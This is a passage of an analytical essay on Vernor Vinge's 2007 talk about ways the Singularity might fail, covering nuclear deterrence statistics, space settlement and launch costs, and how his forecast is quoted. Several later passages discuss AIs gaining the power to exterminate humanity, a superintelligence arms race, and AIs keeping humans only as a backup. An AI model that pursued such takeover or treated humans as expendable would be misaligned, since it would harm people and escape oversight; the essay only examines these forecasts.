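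Surviving the 20th century is weak evidence that MAD was safe. People sometimes defend MAD by pointing out that "it got us through the 20th century alive", but if the chance of destruction had been 90 per cent, a single world would still have survived one time in ten. By the usual 5 per cent standard, one survival rules out only risks above 95 per cent. Ten independent worlds that all survived would rule out risks above about 26 per cent, and a hundred would rule out risks above about 3 per cent. These figures also assume that the worlds resemble one another, and they may not. If an asteroid settlement died because its air supply failed, for example, people on Earth would learn little about nuclear deterrence.

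Vinge considered experimenting on Earth instead of in space settlements. The Golden Age would allow gentle, successive experiments with population size and longer lives, but nobody can be sure of living in that scenario or of choosing only experiments that civilization can survive. Settlements also have the advantage that a disaster on one world need not destroy the others. Bostrom, too, thought the risk of extinction might decline once civilization had spread over several planets and solar systems. Settlements offer less protection against dangers that can travel, such as a war between them.

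### Objections to settling space

Vinge answered four objections. The first is that seeking safety in space distracts people from cleaning up the Earth. He suspected this view was "beyond logical debate", and in 2008 he added that anyone who bets human survival on a kindly Mother Earth is ignoring twentieth-century science. His point is a good reason to want a refuge, but it does not settle how to divide a limited budget between a refuge and Earth.

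Another objection to settling space is that someone else may already be using the places we would move to. Vinge agreed, and he counted whether we are alone and whether the Singularity is possible among the most important practical mysteries people face.

He also saw "some virtue" in the objection that a real space program would be too dangerous in the short term. Cheap access to space, he wrote, is "very close to having a WMD capability", meaning weapons of mass destruction. He did not explain the comparison, but a kilogram at orbital speed carries about seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so a 100-tonne load carries as much as about 700 tonnes of TNT. That is far less than a typical nuclear bomb, but a cheap heavy rocket could also carry many warheads to any place on Earth. Vinge accepted this "hopefully small" risk for greater safety later. His remedy therefore makes the first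 scenario somewhat more likely until the settlements can survive on their own, and he did not estimate how long that would take.

Finally, people object that the solar system has no other home for a civilization and that the stars are too far away. Vinge thought civilizations in the asteroid belt might have more potential for wealth than those on Earth. He also thought that "In the Long Now, the stars are NOT too far". At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a ship would reach the nearest star in a little over 420 years.

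### The price of reaching orbit

Vinge thought the bottleneck was getting payloads from the ground into orbit. In 2007 this cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, the same as around 1980. At such prices he considered talk of humans in space "a doubly gold-plated sham". Payloads had to be small, and making them compact and reliable enough was itself enormously expensive. He urged people to reject any major human spaceflight program that did not first aim to cut the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring it to $500 to $1,000 per kilogram, or very roughly $800 to $1,600 in 2026 dollars.

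Customers do not pay that little yet. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company's 2026 share prospectus, cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. In February 2026 the company raised the list price of a launch from $70 million to $74 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). At the new price, a Falcon 9 carrying its maximum of 23 tonnes to low orbit costs $3,200 per kilogram, but it can lift that much only if SpaceX does not recover the booster. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for data centers in orbit, uses $3,600 per kilogram. Small payloads on shared flights cost $7,000 per kilogram, according to New Space Economy (2026), still within Vinge's 2007 range. After inflation, a customer who fills a whole rocket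 pays perhaps a quarter to a half of the price Vinge quoted.

SpaceX's costs may already have reached his target. Spaceflight Now cites a report that a reusable Falcon 9 launch costs the company $15 million, which would be $1,000 per kilogram even if the rocket carried only 15 tonnes. Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, estimated that growing experience should have cut the rocket's real launch cost by about 70 per cent between 2012 and 2026, while the advertised price fell by less than 6 per cent in real terms. In Rao's model, this happens because SpaceX also needs rockets for its Starlink internet satellites, which account for about three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights. Every launch it sells is one it cannot use for Starlink, so it will not accept less than that launch would have earned there. Lower costs then raise its profits without lowering the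 price for other customers.

Vinge had suggested bringing launch prices down through prizes, basic research by NASA, or promises by governments and large companies to buy a fixed number of tonnes per year from anyone who met a set price. He feared that the most likely way was a military arms race, which might be part of a return to MADness. Starlink has worked much like a promise to buy, except that SpaceX is both buyer and seller. This helps explain why launches became so frequent without becoming much cheaper for other customers.

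Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could change this. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and deployed 26 satellites (Galinger, 2026, *Starship’s real test may begin after launch*). In November the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster came down in the sea, and SpaceX had yet to show that it could quickly refly either part (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). The company aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 per cent, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. According to the orbital data center proposal, customer prices of $200 or less are plausible by the mid-2030s, provided that reuse works and the mass launched keeps growing. That would easily meet Vinge's demand, if SpaceX passed the savings on.

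SpaceX gives "species-level redundancy" as a reason for settling other worlds, which is half of Vinge's argument. But redundancy requires settlements that can survive without Earth, and cheap launches don't guarantee that independence. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) calculated that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually. If it all came from Earth, lifting it to orbit would cost about $6.5 billion a year at $3,600 per kilogram, or $360 million at $200, excluding transport from orbit to the settlement.

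Making the equipment locally would reduce the freight, but in Turyshev's example it raises the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. No one knows whether people can go through pregnancy, grow up and have healthy children of their own in low gravity and under cosmic radiation. Turyshev considers settlements that depend on supplies from Earth a credible goal, but he concludes that a fully independent one "cannot yet be dated". Until settlements are independent, a collapse on Earth would also cut off supplies to the ones Vinge wanted as insurance against it.

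## What the talk changes in the forecast, and how both are quoted

Vinge kept his forecast in the 2007 talk. In a paragraph of the notes meant for people "surfing this talk out of context", he wrote that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". He had told the Accelerating Change conference much the same in September 2005, adding that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing".

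By July 2010, Vinge's friends were asking whether the world was on schedule. Vinge (2010) answered that he had not changed his view or the 2005–2030 window. The 2010 talk is better evidence about his dates than the 2007 notes, which refer only to the "fairly near future."

### What "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" means

In this phrase, Vinge compares the Singularity only with outcomes that are not catastrophes. He gave no probabilities, but suppose someone gives catastrophe a 50 per cent chance, the Singularity 30 per cent, and all other futures together 20 per cent. This person can agree with Vinge and still think the Singularity will probably not happen. If the world avoids catastrophe, the chance of a Singularity rises to 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent.

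The probability of the Singularity could also be lower than half. For example, if the Singularity has a 20 per cent chance and three other survivable futures have 10 per cent each, the Singularity is still the most likely single non-catastrophic outcome, but the other three together are more likely, at 30 per cent.

Vinge pointed out in 2005 that the Singularity itself could be a catastrophe. If half of the 30 per cent in the first example ended badly and counted as catastrophes, the remaining 15 per cent would be less than the 20 per cent for other futures. The Singularity is sure to rank first only if "catastrophe" means a disaster that happens without a Singularity. Vinge probably meant this, since his 2005 notes described *Our Final Hour*, the book he cited for catastrophes, as covering terrible things "that can happen without any singularity". On that reading, he was saying that the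 Singularity was the most likely future if nothing else wrecked civilization first, not that it would go well.

### What the talk adds to the forecast

The talk lists symptoms that the Singularity is not going to happen, such as abandoned software projects and falling demand for better hardware. Readers can use these to revise the odds before the forecast window closes at the end of 2030. With only the window, they would have to wait until then to find out whether Vinge was right.

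The 60 per cent chance in the first example is the same as odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the Singularity. If a run of spectacular software failures is twice as likely without a Singularity as with one, seeing such a run changes the odds to 3 to 4, and the chance falls to about 43 per cent. Vinge expected some failures in either case, so this evidence should not count for much more than that. A lasting fall in demand for advanced chips would be stronger evidence, because most of his routes to superhuman intelligence need better hardware.

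Vinge had suggested symptoms before, including some that would favour his forecast. In a 1998 reply to critics, he named persistent unemployment caused by technology, and successful research organizations that no longer run short of scientists and engineers. The 2007 list gives more detail on how the forecast might fail and arranges many of the symptoms as causes and effects. It sets no thresholds, though, so two people could watch the same projects collapse and disagree about how much that counts against the forecast.

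In the talk, Vinge imagines a scene of puzzled nerds in 2040, when someone who was 35 at his presentation of the 1993 essay would be 82. The scene belongs to a story in which the Singularity has already failed to arrive, so 2040 is not a new deadline. Moving the scene to 2045 would be a mistake, because that is roughly when Kurzweil expected a Singularity, and Bostrom notes that Kurzweil's version is more gradual than Vinge's.

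### How people described the talk

Vinge challenged his own idea in the 2007 talk, but he had done so before. The advance notice, quoted in Portigal's blog post about the event, *Vinge Binge*, wrongly said he would "challenge his own idea for the first time". He had begun a section of the 1993 essay by admitting that "maybe it won't happen at all", and he returned to the possibility in 1998, in 2003 and twice in 2005. An older page on the Long Now site describes the talk more accurately, saying only that Vinge "challenges his own idea".

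The notice also describes the idea imprecisely. It refers to a transformation of humanity "by mid-century", about twenty years after Vinge's window ends, and attributes it to accelerating technology without mentioning superhuman minds.

People who followed the talk thought Vinge still believed in the Singularity. The next day Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reported that he was "not giving up his belief" and kept the word "non-catastrophic" when quoting his sentence. That August, adrianhon (2007) started a discussion of Vinge's work on the community site MetaFilter, titled *Cyberspace, the Singularity, Belief Circles, oh my!* A commenter called lodurr, who had listened to the recording, remembered Vinge's "utter conviction" that the Singularity would happen. Lodurr proposed the rule that when a distinguished scientist or futurist calls something inevitable, they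 are very likely wrong. In reply, adrianhon said that Vinge gives plenty of reasons why the Singularity may not happen. Vinge may have sounded certain that evening, but his notes do not call the Singularity inevitable, and they include the sentence "maybe the Singularity won't happen".

Brand's summary is a more serious source of confusion because it comes from the host. It begins with Vinge declaring that a Singularity in the next few decades is "the most likely outcome". This omits the word "non-catastrophic" and makes the claim much stronger. In the first invented example, where catastrophe is the most likely outcome, Vinge's own sentence is true but Brand's version is false. Vinge may have left the word out when he spoke, but he included it in the notes for all three talks, in 2005, 2007 and 2010.

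The Long Now Foundation also posted the summary's opening lines under Brand's name in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, with a link to the rest. Someone who reads only that post sees the stronger claim but none of the talk's scenarios. In those lines, the transformation comes from artificial intelligences alone, whereas Vinge's definition also includes people who become greater than human.

### "About four hours"

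Vinge had said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. During the questions, Brand asked how long the dangerous period would last in which AIs are smart enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us. Vinge answered "About four hours," according to Brand's summary.

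Vinge was estimating the gap between the power to destroy people and the wisdom not to. Quoted without the question, his answer could easily be mistaken for a forecast of how long the Singularity would take, or of how long humanity would survive it. He gave no calculation and may have been half joking, but the answer fits his view that the whole transition might take less than 100 hours, which he had called a "hard takeoff" in 2005.

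Four hours is not very comforting either, because a machine able to exterminate humanity might need less time than that. In 1993 Vinge named physical extinction as one possible result of the Singularity and suggested that it might not even be the scariest. In 1998 he imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. In the race's final hours, both would take very big chances, and he thought this "might be a real extinction event".

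Vinge explained the idea of a human backup more fully in 2010. He argued that living things depend on one another, and that machines may never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with biological life. Even if they did, disasters can happen to any kind of being, so superhuman minds should welcome ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup". This gives them a reason to keep some humans alive, but not to keep billions or to treat those humans well.

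### The 1993 forecast in other people's words

The most common small error is in quoting the essay's opening. Vinge wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Bostrom's paper and History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, which relies on a Wikipedia article from 2009, both have "Shortly thereafter", though the change doesn't affect the meaning. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes the line correctly. History of Information also calls the essay "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of the essay's first section.

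A wrong date is more misleading. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) dates "The Coming Technological Singularity" to 1983, the year Vinge published his first, much shorter piece on the subject in *Omni* magazine. Anyone who counted thirty years from 1983 would think his forecast had expired in 2013.

Some readers also leave out the condition in Vinge's forecast. In his 1993 essay he wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, say that he considered his arguments sufficient to establish that a radical transformation of humanity was inevitable. They call this position "strong transformationalism" and contrast it with Bostrom's more modest one, which requires that technological development continue and that superintelligence be feasible. But Vinge's essay allows for either condition to fail. The word "if" leaves open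 whether superhuman intelligence is possible at all, and the passage just before it describes a future in which hardware stops improving.

The text does give Fisher and Severini some support. Later in the essay, Vinge wrote that he had argued the Singularity's coming was "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and "the possibilities inherent in technology", so he too dropped the "if". The two passages are consistent if he meant that people could not *choose* to avoid the Singularity, because competition would ensure that somebody built superhuman minds, but only if they were technically possible.

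Vinge was also wary of his own attraction to the word "inevitable". In 1998 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable, and Vinge felt great sympathy with this. But he observed that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the combination is sometimes true, and that people would have to watch what actually happened.

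People can also misstate the forecast when they discuss the end of its thirty years in March 2023, but a critic would be right to say that part of it failed. Vinge had written that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would exist by then, and it did not. The abstract's claim that people would have the "technological means" to create it is harder to judge, because nobody can be sure the means exist until someone uses them.

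Vinge's window runs until the end of 2030, so the passing of 2023 does not show that the whole forecast failed. He gave the window to make "thirty years" more specific, and when his friends asked about the schedule in 2010, he repeated only the window. Even an arrival in 2031 would not strictly contradict him, since he said only that he would be surprised.

### Later citations of the talk

Most of the easily found discussion of the talk dates from 2007. *Vinge* (2007), a one-sentence notice posted that March by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes scenarios in which Singularities "do or do not occur", although all the scenarios Vinge developed in the talk were ones without a Singularity.

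Scholarly citations of the talk are hard to find. Books and the obituaries of March 2024 may contain some, but writers who discuss Vinge usually cite his earlier work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces warnings about extinction to the 1983 piece. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) republished a 2008 interview, recorded a year after the talk, that refers back to the NASA essay from fifteen years before.

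Vinge had already used the phrase "Failed Dreams" in his 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay about the novel, explains that the human characters use it for the things they can never have. Anyone who writes about failed dreams and Vinge may have taken the phrase from the novel, so it is not a reliable sign of the talk's influence.

The talk is obscure, but Vinge lists it with the 1993 essay among ten talks and articles in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Its obscurity matters because the talk is his longest discussion of how the forecast could fail. Readers who know only the opening lines of the 1993 essay can easily assume he never considered that possibility.

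### The window in late 2026

In December 2026 Vinge's window has about four years left, and some people in the industry believe that the transition is already under way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, who said in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The paper takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself without human help, and asks whether AI has crossed it. Vinge forecast the creation of superhuman minds, so a takeoff that has only started does not fulfil his forecast. But he also warned in 2005 that if the transition took years, people might argue about exactly when it began and ended. That argument could continue past the end of the window.
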